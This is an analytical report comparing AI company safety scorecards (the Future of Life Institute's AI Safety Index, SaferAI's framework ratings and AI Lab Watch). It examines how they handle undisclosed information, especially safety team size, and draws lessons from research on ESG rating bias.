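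In Existential Safety, the three leaders scored above the rest only because of their research records and their support for outside researchers. The research indicator draws on a list of publications from the website AI Lab Watch. A developer with many safety researchers who publish little would get less credit on this indicator than one with a small team that publishes everything.

### Several rules for silence

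Reviewers don't always have to assume the worst about a company that publishes nothing. One indicator in Current Harms concerns whether users can remove a model's safeguards by training it further. If a company has published nothing about letting users train its most advanced model, the institute assumes the public can't. This favours the company, but it is sensible, because a company can't offer the public something and keep it secret.

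For the watermarking indicator, the sheets credit DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud with labelling AI-generated content because a Chinese national standard requires it and the government enforces the rule. They cite no disclosure by the companies themselves.

The index handles missing test results in yet another way, by averaging the results that exist. It includes a dashboard by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that averages six tests, with lower scores being better. Alibaba Cloud's model has no result on the test of whether AI agents resist malicious instructions, so its published average of 56.32 covers only the other five. The models from xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each scored about 90 on the missing test. With a 90, Alibaba Cloud's model would have averaged about 62 and dropped from fifth to seventh among the eight models with scores.

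Meta's Muse Spark has no results on any of the four benchmark indicators. The domain has no fixed weights, so each reviewer had to decide how much the missing results mattered. They had other evidence for Meta's D-, including a $375 million jury finding over child safety.

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received an F for Risk Assessment but a C- for Current Harms, where outsiders can test the models. Openness probably accounts for part of that difference. But the domains also measure different things, and a model can reliably refuse harmful requests even if its developer never checked whether it could help somebody build a weapon.

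The institute admits that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice, so it chose indicators for which it could find meaningful differences between companies. For example, companies rarely disclose how much they invest in protecting their model weights from theft, so the institute looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. This avoids guessing at an undisclosed amount, but it also leaves the amount of a safety resource out of the index because companies don't publish it.

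### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which finished last, objected that the index's framework doesn't suit its approach. The objection has some merit for open models. Mistral lets anyone download the weights of its most advanced model. The Foundation Model Transparency Index rewards this as openness, while the AI Safety Index treats it as a risk because users can remove the safeguards. Both judgements are reasonable, but a company that believes in open models will do worse on the AI Safety Index.

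The Existential Safety category is also a poor fit for a company whose leaders, according to the Future of Life Institute, consistently downplay existential risk. They are unlikely to publish a detailed strategy against a risk they doubt. Whether that excuses the F depends on whether they are right, which the index can't show.

The objection doesn't explain the rest of Mistral's results. DeepSeek and Z.ai also release the weights of their most advanced models, and both scored higher. Mistral's model came last on all four benchmark indicators. It scored 0.67 on HELM Safety, where the next-lowest model scored 0.80. On Stanford's AIR-Bench, which measures how often models refuse requests that break laws or company policies, it scored 0.40, and no other model scored below 0.77. These benchmarks measure the model's behaviour, so publishing a long safety framework would not have improved its scores.

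### Three indicators for whistleblowing and none for safety resources

The index already separates openness from substance in its three whistleblowing indicators. One covers how accessible and complete a company's published policy is. Another rates the policy against international best practice. The third covers the company's record, including whether employees feel able to report safety concerns and what happened to those who did.

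Meta shows why the distinction is useful, because an indicator that only checked for a published whistleblowing policy would have missed both the quality of Meta's policy and the company's conduct. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published their policies, so Meta does badly on openness. The institute still considers Meta's policy reasonable, based on what it could learn. Meta's record is worse than its policy, because the company has enforced a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that stops somebody from criticising it.

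The separation doesn't solve the problem of missing evidence. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies. The institute notes that a lack of reported incidents doesn't demonstrate robust accountability, and a company might have no reported incidents because its employees are afraid to speak. All three companies received an F for Governance & Accountability. Because individual grades are confidential, readers can't see whether the more lenient reviewers gave higher marks.

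The published grade doesn't preserve the separation either, because reviewers give one letter for the whole domain, which also covers a company's legal structure. A reader who sees only Meta's D+ can't tell that its policy is better than its record. The full report gives the details.

None of the index's 37 indicators covers how much staff, computing power or money a company puts into safety, or whether it publishes those figures. The closest indicator covers support for outside safety research, including funding and access to models, but not the company's own teams. The institute asks companies about their safety teams in its survey, but no indicator is devoted to the answers.

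## The AI Safety Index's question about safety team size

In each of the last three editions of the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute's survey has asked companies how many people work on their safety teams. In those editions, only xAI and Z.ai gave a number.

### What the survey asks

The question applies to any team "focused primarily on technical AI safety research". The survey's examples include testing for dangerous capabilities, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and AI control (preventing a model from causing harm even if it tries to). A company should give each team's name, mission and "approximate number of full-time equivalent technical staff" (researchers and research engineers).

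The mission description should separate two kinds of work. Immediate product safety includes preventing jailbreaks and building classifiers that catch harmful content. Longer-term research includes interpretability and training models to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehaviour. Without this distinction, a company with 50 people blocking jailbreaks would look the same as one with 50 people working out how to control future systems.

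The question doesn't cover the company's total number of technical staff, so readers need another source to calculate what share of them work on safety. The same part of the survey has no question about safety compute or budgets.

The institute publishes the companies' full responses in an appendix, so a company that tells the reviewers how many safety staff it has also tells its competitors. In the earlier example of three developers, B had 150 safety staff and kept the number private. B would have had to make that number public to get any credit for it in this survey.

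### The answers in 2026

| Company | Safety teams named in Summer 2026 | Number of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Safety Center, for immediate product safety | "10+" |
| OpenAI | Safety Systems and Alignment, with eight subteams and projects | None given |
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards "and more" | None given |
| Meta | Preparedness, red teaming and alignment; AI security | None given |
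| Google DeepMind | No answer appears | None given |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI | Returned no survey | None given |

Google DeepMind's cell appears to be empty, although the company answered other questions in the same part of the survey. It may have skipped this one, but a mistake in the table is also possible, because in the row directly above, an answer about Google's 3.1 Pro model appears under both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The empty cell is therefore poor evidence about Google DeepMind's openness. It also doesn't suggest that the company lacks a safety team, since the index credits its safety research.

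OpenAI and Anthropic said more than Z.ai about what their teams do. OpenAI's list includes work on detecting scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own goals, and on automating alignment research. Anthropic added links to its teams' web pages. But a list of eight subteams and projects could describe the work of 20 people or several hundred, so Z.ai's two-digit minimum headcount is more informative about the amount of safety resources.

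### Who began and who stopped giving numbers

The wording of the question has barely changed since Summer 2025, so the answers are easy to compare.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Teams, no number | Teams, no number | Teams, no number |
| Anthropic | No survey | Teams, no number | Teams, no number |
| Google DeepMind | No survey | No answer appears | No answer appears |
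| Meta | No survey | No survey | Teams, no number |
| Z.ai | Declined to answer | 20 to 30 | 10+ |
| xAI | 4 | No answer appears | No survey |

DeepSeek returned no survey in any of these editions. Neither did Alibaba Cloud, which joined the index in Winter 2025, or Mistral, which joined in Summer 2026. Companies returned 13 surveys in total, and three of them included a figure for safety team size.

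xAI gave the most precise answer of all in Summer 2025. The separate sheet of responses from the Future of Life Institute (2025) shows three full-time equivalents on a team called "AI Safety Engineer" and one on "Product Safety". In the next edition xAI returned the survey but apparently left this question blank, and in 2026 it returned nothing.

Z.ai, by contrast, became more willing to answer. In Summer 2025, then called Zhipu AI, it said the information was confidential. By winter it gave a range but preferred not to describe the teams' mission. In 2026 it described the mission but gave a less precise number.

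OpenAI has given more detail over time but has never disclosed the size of its safety staff. Its first answer was one sentence saying it had multiple teams. In the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 report, OpenAI named two leaders and seven subteams and projects, and its 2026 answer added an eighth, Preparedness. An index that scored these answers on detail would record steady improvement, but the answers don't show whether OpenAI's safety staff grew or shrank.

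### What counts as safety staff

Z.ai's two answers don't establish whether its safety staff shrank, grew or stayed the same, because they cover different teams and the second has no upper limit. The Winter 2025 answer was 20 to 30 people across the company's evaluation, safety and post-training teams. The 2026 answer, about half a year later, was "10+" for the Safety Center alone.

The inclusion of the post-training team matters most. In post-training, a developer shapes how a model responds after it has learned from vast amounts of text. Some of this work teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, but much of it makes the model more useful. One of the main techniques is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The survey lists RLHF as an example of immediate product safety, so Z.ai could argue that it had followed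 the instructions. If OpenAI or Anthropic read the instructions the same way, they could add many people to their totals without hiring anyone.

It is also doubtful whether security staff count as safety staff. Meta listed its AI Security Team, although none of the survey's examples of safety research is about security. Protecting a model from hackers makes it safer, because someone who stole it could remove its safeguards. But it also protects the company's commercial secrets, so a developer with no interest in safety would still pay for it.

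Even xAI's precise answer doesn't show how its effort was split between product safety and longer-term research. Its three-person team did both, and the survey collects only one number per team, so longer-term research could have taken anything from a small fraction of one person's time to nearly all of three people's. The answer does show that the total was tiny, which matters more for most purposes.

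The survey's instructions are to count each person once, under their primary team. This prevents companies from counting the same researcher more than once, but it miscounts people who divide their time. Suppose a company has 30 engineers who each spend a third of their time on safety but belong to product teams. They do as much safety work as ten full-time staff, but the company would report none of them. Another company could have ten people on a dedicated safety team who spend half their time helping with product launches. It would report ten, even though they do half as much safety work as the first company's engineers.

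Nobody outside the companies can check the numbers either, and Z.ai's answers to another question are a reason for caution. In both 2025 surveys, it chose the option that its safety framework was published and implementation was in progress. Yet the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 report advised the company to publish the framework it had promised at the Seoul summit, and in 2026 Z.ai answered that it had no official published framework. It may have misunderstood the options. Outsiders could spot this discrepancy because anyone can look for a published framework, but they have no similar way to check whether 20 to 30 people work on safety at Z.ai.

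### How information about teams reached the grades

The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers the survey results and evidence sheets on 3 June 2026, so every reviewer could see Z.ai's answer of "10+". The remarks in the institute's report refer only to the existence of teams, for example where it explains why Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud rose slightly in Safety Frameworks.

Alibaba Cloud received the same kind of credit as Z.ai without returning a survey, so the reviewers must have learned about its team elsewhere. They probably had in mind its safety strategy, which the report praises for involving both the team behind its Qwen models and Alibaba's security team. Z.ai gave a rough number and Alibaba Cloud gave none, and both received a D- in the domain.

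The credit added little to the companies' overall scores. Safety Frameworks counts for a sixth of that score, and a D- means a company averaged less than 1.0 in the domain. Even if the reviewers had awarded all of those points for the teams, the credit would have added less than 0.17 overall. Without it, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would still have finished ahead of xAI, which was more than 0.2 points behind both. The credit could only have affected which of the two came first, since they finished 0.01 apart.

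Z.ai's earlier grades also don't show that the number had an effect. Z.ai received an F in Safety Frameworks in Summer 2025, when it declined to answer, and a D- in Winter 2025, when it reported 20 to 30 people, but the panel and other evidence about Z.ai also changed between those editions. Z.ai kept its D- in 2026 with a lower number, while Alibaba Cloud rose from an F to a D- without giving one. Reviewers choose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so nobody outside the panel can calculate how much a disclosed number affects a grade.

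Answering the survey at all does count, under an Information Sharing indicator. For Summer 2025, the evidence sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists "Survey response submitted" for OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI alike. xAI had disclosed that it had four safety staff, OpenAI had given no number, and Zhipu AI had refused to discuss its teams. The sheet links to the responses, so a reviewer could have read these details. In Winter 2025 the institute praised Anthropic and Google DeepMind for becoming more transparent by completing the survey, although Anthropic had given no headcount and Google DeepMind had apparently left the question about team size blank.

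A company can get a high grade without giving a number. Anthropic and OpenAI finished first and second in all three editions without giving one, and Anthropic didn't return the survey in Summer 2025. Their safety teams may be the largest in the industry, in which case the ranking would also reflect team size, but the survey answers don't show whether they are.

### Four safety staff and fourth place

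In the Summer 2025 results, xAI, which disclosed four safety staff, came fourth with a score of 1.23, while Meta, which returned no survey, came fifth with 1.06. This is the closest the index comes to an open company with a small safety team outscoring a silent company with a larger one.

xAI owed its lead to Information Sharing, where it received a C+ and Meta a D. Subtracting that domain from the published totals, as in the earlier calculation for 2026, leaves xAI with an average of 0.94 to 1.02 across the other five domains, and Meta with 1.01 to 1.07. Meta would therefore almost certainly have finished level with xAI or ahead of it.

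The case does not prove the point, for two reasons. Meta, a much bigger company, may well have had more than four people working on safety, but it gave no figure. The reviewers may also have ignored xAI's number. Information Sharing had six indicators at the time, including whether a company published its system prompts and whether its leaders spoke openly about extreme risks, and xAI could have earned its C+ on those alone. The result does show that openness in general could raise a company with a tiny safety team by one place in the ranking.

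In the Winter 2025 index, Z.ai reported 20 to 30 safety staff, and Meta again returned no survey. According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai scored 1.12 and Meta 1.10. Without the Information Sharing score, Meta would have led by more than 0.1. Because Meta did not respond, it is again impossible to tell which company had more safety staff.

In 2026, Meta returned the survey for the first time in this period and climbed from sixth place to fourth. Its Information Sharing grade rose from a D- to a D+. It named its safety teams without giving their size, so this improvement didn't depend on disclosing a headcount either.

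### Judgements about size without numbers

The Future of Life Institute has commented on the amount of safety resources mainly for companies that gave it no figures. In Summer 2025 it told OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity" and Meta to invest significantly more in technical safety research. In Winter 2025 it credited Anthropic with "substantial investment in technical safety research". In 2026 it advised xAI to build a substantial safety team, after xAI had stopped answering.

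The companies that disclosed the size of their safety teams received no advice about it. The recommendations to xAI in Summer 2025 concerned its risk assessments, safety framework and whistleblowing policy. Oddly, the institute commented on the size of OpenAI's team, which was unknown, but not on xAI's team of four. It described that year's recommendations as examples of improvements that would take relatively modest effort. That might explain why it didn't ask xAI to hire a whole team, although rebuilding OpenAI's lost capacity seems to require more than modest effort.

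Reviewers can base these judgements on outside evidence. They can see how much research a company publishes, and the institute uses investigative journalism to learn about practices that companies don't disclose. Anthropic, for example, couldn't have produced its published safety research without a good number of researchers. Outside evidence can also reveal changes a company would rather not mention, such as the departure of many of its safety staff. It works less well for companies that publish little and get little press coverage, and it gives only a rough idea of team size.

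The institute's criteria for choosing indicators help explain why it hasn't made team size one of them. In Summer 2025 it wanted indicators that reveal real differences in companies' "investments and priorities", which team size would do well. It also required enough public evidence to evaluate every company. Team size didn't meet that requirement, because only one of the seven companies gave a number that summer. It still wouldn't meet it in 2026, when only one of nine did.

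The old survey answers are still useful, particularly for xAI. The company reported only four safety staff a year before the Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that it lacked a meaningful safety team. That answer supports the finding because it makes a small team much more likely than a large hidden one. xAI could have hired many more people since the survey, but it has not disclosed a newer number.

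## SaferAI's ratings and AI Lab Watch

Two other scorecards aim to grade how well companies manage the risks of their AI systems, using published evidence. SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, rates companies' written plans for managing catastrophic risks. AI Lab Watch (2025), a website that Zach Stein-Perlman maintained until September 2025, graded a wider range of safety work. The AI Safety Index draws on both.

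### What SaferAI rates

SaferAI based its first ratings, in October 2024, on everything a company had made public, including research papers. SaferAI's post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes the ratings as a test of how well developers implement risk management, on a scale where "strong" begins above 4 out of 5. No company scored near 4. The news report *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* said that Anthropic ranked first of six companies and xAI ranked last, with 0 out of 5.

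SaferAI has since narrowed the evidence to one document per company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates only the safety frameworks, or written safety plans, that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. It gives three reasons for excluding other evidence. A framework is a lasting commitment, while a research paper may describe something a company did once. Some companies publish far more than others, so using all of it could favour the large ones. Model cards vary too much in depth to compare fairly.

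SaferAI's ratings use 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total. A company scores 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion, where 0 means that its framework doesn't mention the matter. A firm promise earns more than a phrase such as "we may consider".

| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation |
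|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
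| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |

A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent. (The paper's summary gives 51, but the four group scores in its results average 54.) SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third.

Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 34 percent for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, which is no longer in force. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five later versions, the last from July 2026.

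### Credit for promising sufficient resources

One criterion under risk governance requires an executive risk officer "with sufficient resources", who must have the staff to do the job. SaferAI doesn't say how many staff would be sufficient, and no governance criterion covers a safety budget or computing power.

Anthropic earned 75 percent on this criterion, the highest score. Its policy creates a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources". Stelling and colleagues don't quote a number of staff or a sum of money. They had reservations because they couldn't tell whether the officer makes decisions about risk or advises and challenges the people who do. Anthropic therefore earned credit for a stated commitment, and its score could be the same whether the officer had three staff or 30.

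Eight companies scored zero on this criterion, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though either of those two could have more people managing risk than Anthropic does. The criterion is worth only about 0.8 percent of the total, so Anthropic gained about 0.6 points from it, but Anthropic leads OpenAI by just one point.

Three more criteria outside governance involve resources, and two of them concern open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers not listed in advance. A framework should describe the resources, time and access these testers get and justify why they are adequate. No company scored above 10 percent on either criterion. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published an earlier set of scores in SaferAI's format, with a separate criterion for whether a company's own red teaming had an adequate method, including resources and time. All five companies in that set scored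 0 percent on this criterion.

For the other criterion, which covers elicitation, SaferAI wants details such as how much compute a company uses to fine-tune a model for a test. But Anthropic and Microsoft each earned 75 percent by listing methods without quantities. The four criteria together make up about 7 percent of the total score, and resources are only part of what each one covers.

SaferAI does reward companies for giving numbers on other subjects. Anthropic got 100 percent for how often it promises to repeat its evaluations, because it specified both a time interval and an increase in computing power that would trigger new tests. Naver, a South Korean technology company, got 90 percent for promising tests every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. OpenAI got zero. Outsiders can more easily catch a missed deadline than prove that resources were insufficient. But Naver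 could keep to its schedule with two testers or 50, so the promise doesn't show how many people it assigns to testing.

SaferAI would give a developer no credit for publishing its safety headcount on its website unless the developer also put the number in its framework. The same applies to the compute figures that Anthropic released in September 2026. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by contrast, accepts a company's disclosures wherever they appear.

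### Good documents and good practice

Stelling and colleagues concede that a company with strong internal practices could score below one with weaker practices and clearer documents. The risk culture scores, 58 percent for xAI and 12 percent for Google DeepMind, show how this might happen. xAI earned part of its score by stating in its framework that it "seriously considers safety and security". Yet it reported only four safety staff in the summer of 2025, and a team that small is unlikely to have matched Google DeepMind's safety research.

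The two companies also tied on risk identification and risk analysis. Google DeepMind finished four points ahead overall because it described its protective measures much better.

SaferAI defends its ratings by arguing that its criteria cover practices companies ought to document publicly, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This is a fair way to judge a document meant to let outsiders hold a company to account. But the score is weaker evidence of how the company manages risk internally, and weaker still of how many people do that work.

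A rating can also be too high, because a company may not keep its promises. xAI, for example, committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't tell these cases apart without independent audits.

SaferAI's scorers looked only at frameworks, but readers can easily miss this because the scale describes the top scores in terms of "implementation". Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explained a score of 100 percent as meaning that a company had implemented measures in an exemplary fashion.

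### Companies without a framework

SaferAI doesn't score companies that haven't published a framework. Stelling and colleagues name six companies that promised a framework at the Seoul summit but hadn't published one, including Mistral and Z.ai. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework.

Leaving these companies out avoids guessing about their practices, but it makes the bottom of the table misleading. Cohere kept its promise and ranks last with 8 percent, while Mistral broke the same promise and doesn't appear. SaferAI did grade Mistral in its first ratings, which also used other public documents, and called its risk management "very weak".

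Under SaferAI's rules, a company that publishes a framework therefore gets zero for any subject the framework omits, but a company that publishes no framework gets none of the 65 possible zeros.

### AI Lab Watch's categories and weights

Stein-Perlman listed actions that companies could take against extreme risks, collected public information on what they were doing, and scored them in seven categories. These are the scores of July 2025:

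| Category | Weight | Anthropic | DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
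| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Weighted score | | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

No category covers the size of a company's safety staff, budget or compute. The weights depend partly on how important something is for safety and partly on how informative the evidence is, so a very important practice can still count for little if outsiders can hardly observe it. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that some important variables were hard to measure and that his list left things out. He didn't name the amount of safety resources, but it would fit that description.

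Publishing an evaluation wasn't enough to earn full marks. AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard* announced a second website to analyse companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. An article by the same writer argued that the companies' evaluation reports mostly don't support their claims. Even Anthropic got less than half the marks for risk assessment.

He called the scores and weights largely judgement calls and wrote that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers". In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he admitted that he didn't "feel great about the numbers". When a reader asked why the site had so many numbers, he replied that they were much better than nothing or any existing substitute.

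The site has had no maintainer since September 2025. Stein-Perlman wrote in his notice that he might return or hand the site to somebody else, but he gave no reason for stopping. The site's last scores differ slightly from those in the table. For instance, OpenAI's score on misuse prevention had risen from 5 to 9 percent.

AI Lab Watch and SaferAI disagree most visibly about Meta. AI Lab Watch put Meta 16 points behind Google DeepMind, while SaferAI put it one point ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains firmer commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring models after release, and that Google DeepMind's uses more discretionary wording. They consider the two assessments complementary. A reader who wants to know which company does more safety work would probably learn more from AI Lab Watch, because it assesses more than promises.

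### What published research adds to the score

AI Lab Watch's research category comes closest to rewarding the amount of safety resources a lab has. It accounts for about 9.5 of Anthropic's 27 points and almost 4 of Meta's 5. Removing it and scaling up the other weights would drop Meta's score below 1 percent and move xAI up to fourth place with about 3 percent.

Most of xAI's score came from sharing information on risks, and without that category it too would fall below 1 percent. If published research had not counted, xAI, with its tiny safety team, would have ranked above Meta and Microsoft, largely because of its openness. The gaps are only two or three points on judgement-based scores, and nobody outside Meta or Microsoft knows how many safety staff they had. But counting research moved the ranking in a plausible direction, because a company can't publish much research without paying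 researchers.

Stein-Perlman wanted companies to publish their research so that it would improve safety at other companies, and in this category he also gave credit for mentoring outside researchers and giving them deep access to models. The category wasn't designed to measure how much research a company does, so a secret study deserves less credit than a published one even if the scorer knows about both. B, the silent developer with 150 safety staff in the earlier example, would score badly if its staff worked only on internal problems. That score would reasonably reflect B's contribution to the field, but it would be a poor measure of how many safety staff B has.

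### Counting safety papers

The number of safety papers credited to a company depends heavily on which work is included, though a count looks more objective than a percentage score based on judgement. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorts 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by research topic. It includes papers that a company published on its website or whose first author listed the company as an affiliation. It leaves out findings that companies released in other forms. It also leaves out unpublished research, which companies may have commercial reasons to keep from competitors.

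The first-author rule can distort a comparison of staff. A company researcher's contribution to a university-led paper doesn't count unless the company also puts the paper on its site. A paper adds one to the count whether it has one author or 30 company authors.

Google merged its Brain group into DeepMind in April 2023, and the study counts Brain's work only from then on, so a later rise in Google DeepMind's papers could come from moving existing researchers under a new name. The study doesn't count papers from Meta, Microsoft or the rest of Google.

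*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) has a newer count, but it covers generative AI research in general. Adjusted for authorship, the totals are 969 papers for Google DeepMind, 64 for OpenAI and 62 for Anthropic. Yet Stein-Perlman rated Anthropic higher than Google DeepMind for boosting safety research, so total output is evidently a poor guide to how much a company contributes on safety.

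The 80 safety papers and the roughly 1,100 papers from the same three companies come from studies that count differently, so the 7 percent or so you get by dividing them isn't a valid safety share. The newer study combines Google and DeepMind, while the older one leaves out part of Google, and only the newer one adjusts for authorship. Even a properly matched share of papers could overstate the share of staff working on safety, because safety teams may publish a larger part of their work than teams building commercial products.

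Trends are also hard to interpret. The 2025 study finds some evidence that companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. If the company's safety papers also fell, a scorecard based on them would record a decline whether it had moved researchers to other work or kept them and published less.

SaferAI stopped considering research partly because companies with more resources publish more. That is a sensible reason to leave research out of a rating of risk management, but a measure of safety resources would count papers because of that same connection between resources and output.

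### The meaning of a zero

The two scorecards treat missing information differently, even for a single practice. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper, but it got 0 percent because the framework that SaferAI rated doesn't commit to the practice. Stelling and colleagues argue that the paper might describe a discontinued experiment. Their score reflects only the framework, regardless of what Anthropic has published elsewhere.

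AI Lab Watch's zeros are harder to interpret, because a zero could mean that a company had published nothing relevant or that what it had published fell far short. Stein-Perlman gave five of the seven companies, including Microsoft, 0 percent for preparing for extreme security. Microsoft had published something about security, since SaferAI gave it 49 percent for its measures to contain models and prevent theft. But AI Lab Watch used a much higher standard, protection against top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers.

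This matters especially for security, because a company may have good reasons to keep its defences private. Stein-Perlman's site let readers click on a cell to see the details behind it, which could help them interpret a score of zero.

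## What company sustainability ratings show about rewarding disclosure

Rating agencies have offered investors ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records since the 1980s. These ratings cover matters such as pollution, the treatment of workers and the independence of company boards. Companies in the United States have mostly decided for themselves what to report on these matters, so ESG ratings, like AI scorecards, have to rely on uneven information.

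ESG researchers have far more data than researchers studying AI lab scorecards. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) covers six rating agencies, which each rated between 1,665 and 9,662 companies in 2014, while the AI Safety Index covers nine companies. With thousands of companies, researchers can check whether high scores go to those that behave well or to those that publish a lot.

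### Do scores follow disclosure or conduct?

Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2022), in *Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?*, ran such a check on US companies. To measure behaviour without relying on what companies chose to say, they used Violation Tracker, a database of penalties from more than 50 federal agencies for offences such as unsafe workplaces and illegal pollution. They took carbon emissions data from Trucost, a vendor that estimates emissions for many companies that don't disclose them. For openness they used Bloomberg's ESG disclosure score, which measures how much a company reports, regardless of whether the reported figures are good or bad.

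The study tested two sets of ratings, KLD and Asset4, on roughly 9,000 observations each, where one observation is one company in one year. It compared each company with itself in other years and accounted for changes in its sales, profits and debt.

| Change at a company | KLD score | Asset4 score |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg disclosure score rises by 10 points | 0.11 higher (weak evidence) | 3.5 higher |
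| Company discloses its direct emissions | 0.38 higher | 3.9 higher |
| Direct emissions per unit of revenue rise | No clear change | Slightly higher (weak evidence) |
| Penalties for breaking federal law rise | No clear change | No clear change |

A company could therefore expect a higher score for publishing its emissions, but no extra credit for a low figure. In the 2014 data of Berg and colleagues, the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores are spread around their average, was 1.76 points for KLD and about 31 for Asset4. Disclosing emissions raised a company's score by only about a fifth of a standard deviation at KLD and an eighth at Asset4, which could move it past close rivals but rarely from the bottom of a ranking to the top.

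Because the method compares each company only with itself, it can't detect a constant penalty, as it would be if KLD had always marked down a heavy polluter by the same amount. Disclosure can also accompany real improvements. A company that hires its first environmental manager may start to measure its emissions and adopt new safeguards in the same year, and an agency could be rewarding the safeguards rather than the disclosure. Raghunandan and Rajgopal suggest that companies with more to hide may have a stronger incentive to volunteer information that raises their scores.

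They also compared the holdings of 147 US mutual funds that described themselves as ESG funds, and may have relied on such scores, with those of 2,428 other funds from the same managers between 2010 and 2018. The ESG funds held companies with higher scores. They had about 9 percentage points more of their money in companies that disclosed direct emissions, but the companies they held did not have lower direct emissions. The ESG funds also had nearly 4 percentage points more of their money in companies penalized for labour violations that year.

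The labour result is weaker than it looks, because the median penalty was under $20,000 and the main comparison adjusts for the funds' mix of industries but not for the size of the companies they hold. A company with 200,000 workers is more likely to commit at least one violation in a year than one with 2,000, and it probably publishes more too. According to the paper's summary, ESG funds also hold companies with higher emissions per unit of revenue, but in the detailed results this is true only of indirect emissions from sources such as suppliers.

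A newer study, *Beyond Greenwashing* (2026), examined what fund managers write about ESG in their letters to shareholders and concluded that broad concerns about greenwashing, or false environmental claims, are overstated. Some kinds of disclosure came before improvements in a fund's ESG scores, while "opportunistic" disclosures came before declines. This gives scorers a reason to look at a disclosure's content instead of its length. But the study measures improvement with ESG scores, and if those scores partly reward disclosure, a fund could raise its score by buying shares in companies that publish more.

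### Large companies and the work of reporting

Publishing sustainability data takes staff and money, which large companies have more of. *The Influence of Firm Size on the ESG Score* (Drempetic, Klein and Zwergel, 2020) found that Asset4 scores were higher for companies that were larger, had more resources for providing ESG data, or had more data available. The paper explains this by organizational legitimacy, the idea that companies need society to see their conduct as acceptable. Large companies attract more attention, so they have more reason to report.

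These correlations can't show that the ratings are unfair, because a large company may also spend more on cleaner factories and so deserve some of its higher score. Drempetic and colleagues ask whether the scoring method favours large companies but don't claim to have settled the question.

Refinitiv, which took over Asset4's ratings, later said it had reduced the advantage of larger companies. Two of the three researchers tested this claim with a new colleague in *Size bias in refinitiv ESG data* (Dobrick, Klein and Zwergel) and found that the advantage remained. According to a summary by the investment firm Mirova, *Size Bias in Refinitiv Datasets*, they measured size by employees, assets, revenue and market value, and found that the bias had grown since 2019.

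The effect isn't universal, however. *The influence of firm size on ESG score controlling for ratings agency* (2022) found that larger companies scored higher at every agency it examined, but by different amounts. Within individual industries at individual agencies, it often found no significant relationship between size and score. These results cast doubt on the legitimacy explanation, since public attention to a large company should affect its scores at every agency in much the same way.

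AI developers don't fully fit the ESG pattern either. Putting effort into reporting raised developers' scores in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, but small start-ups beat some of the largest developers. A small company can write a report covering 100 indicators if it wants to. A scorecard with several hundred questions might give large developers more of an advantage.

### Why more disclosure can produce more disagreement

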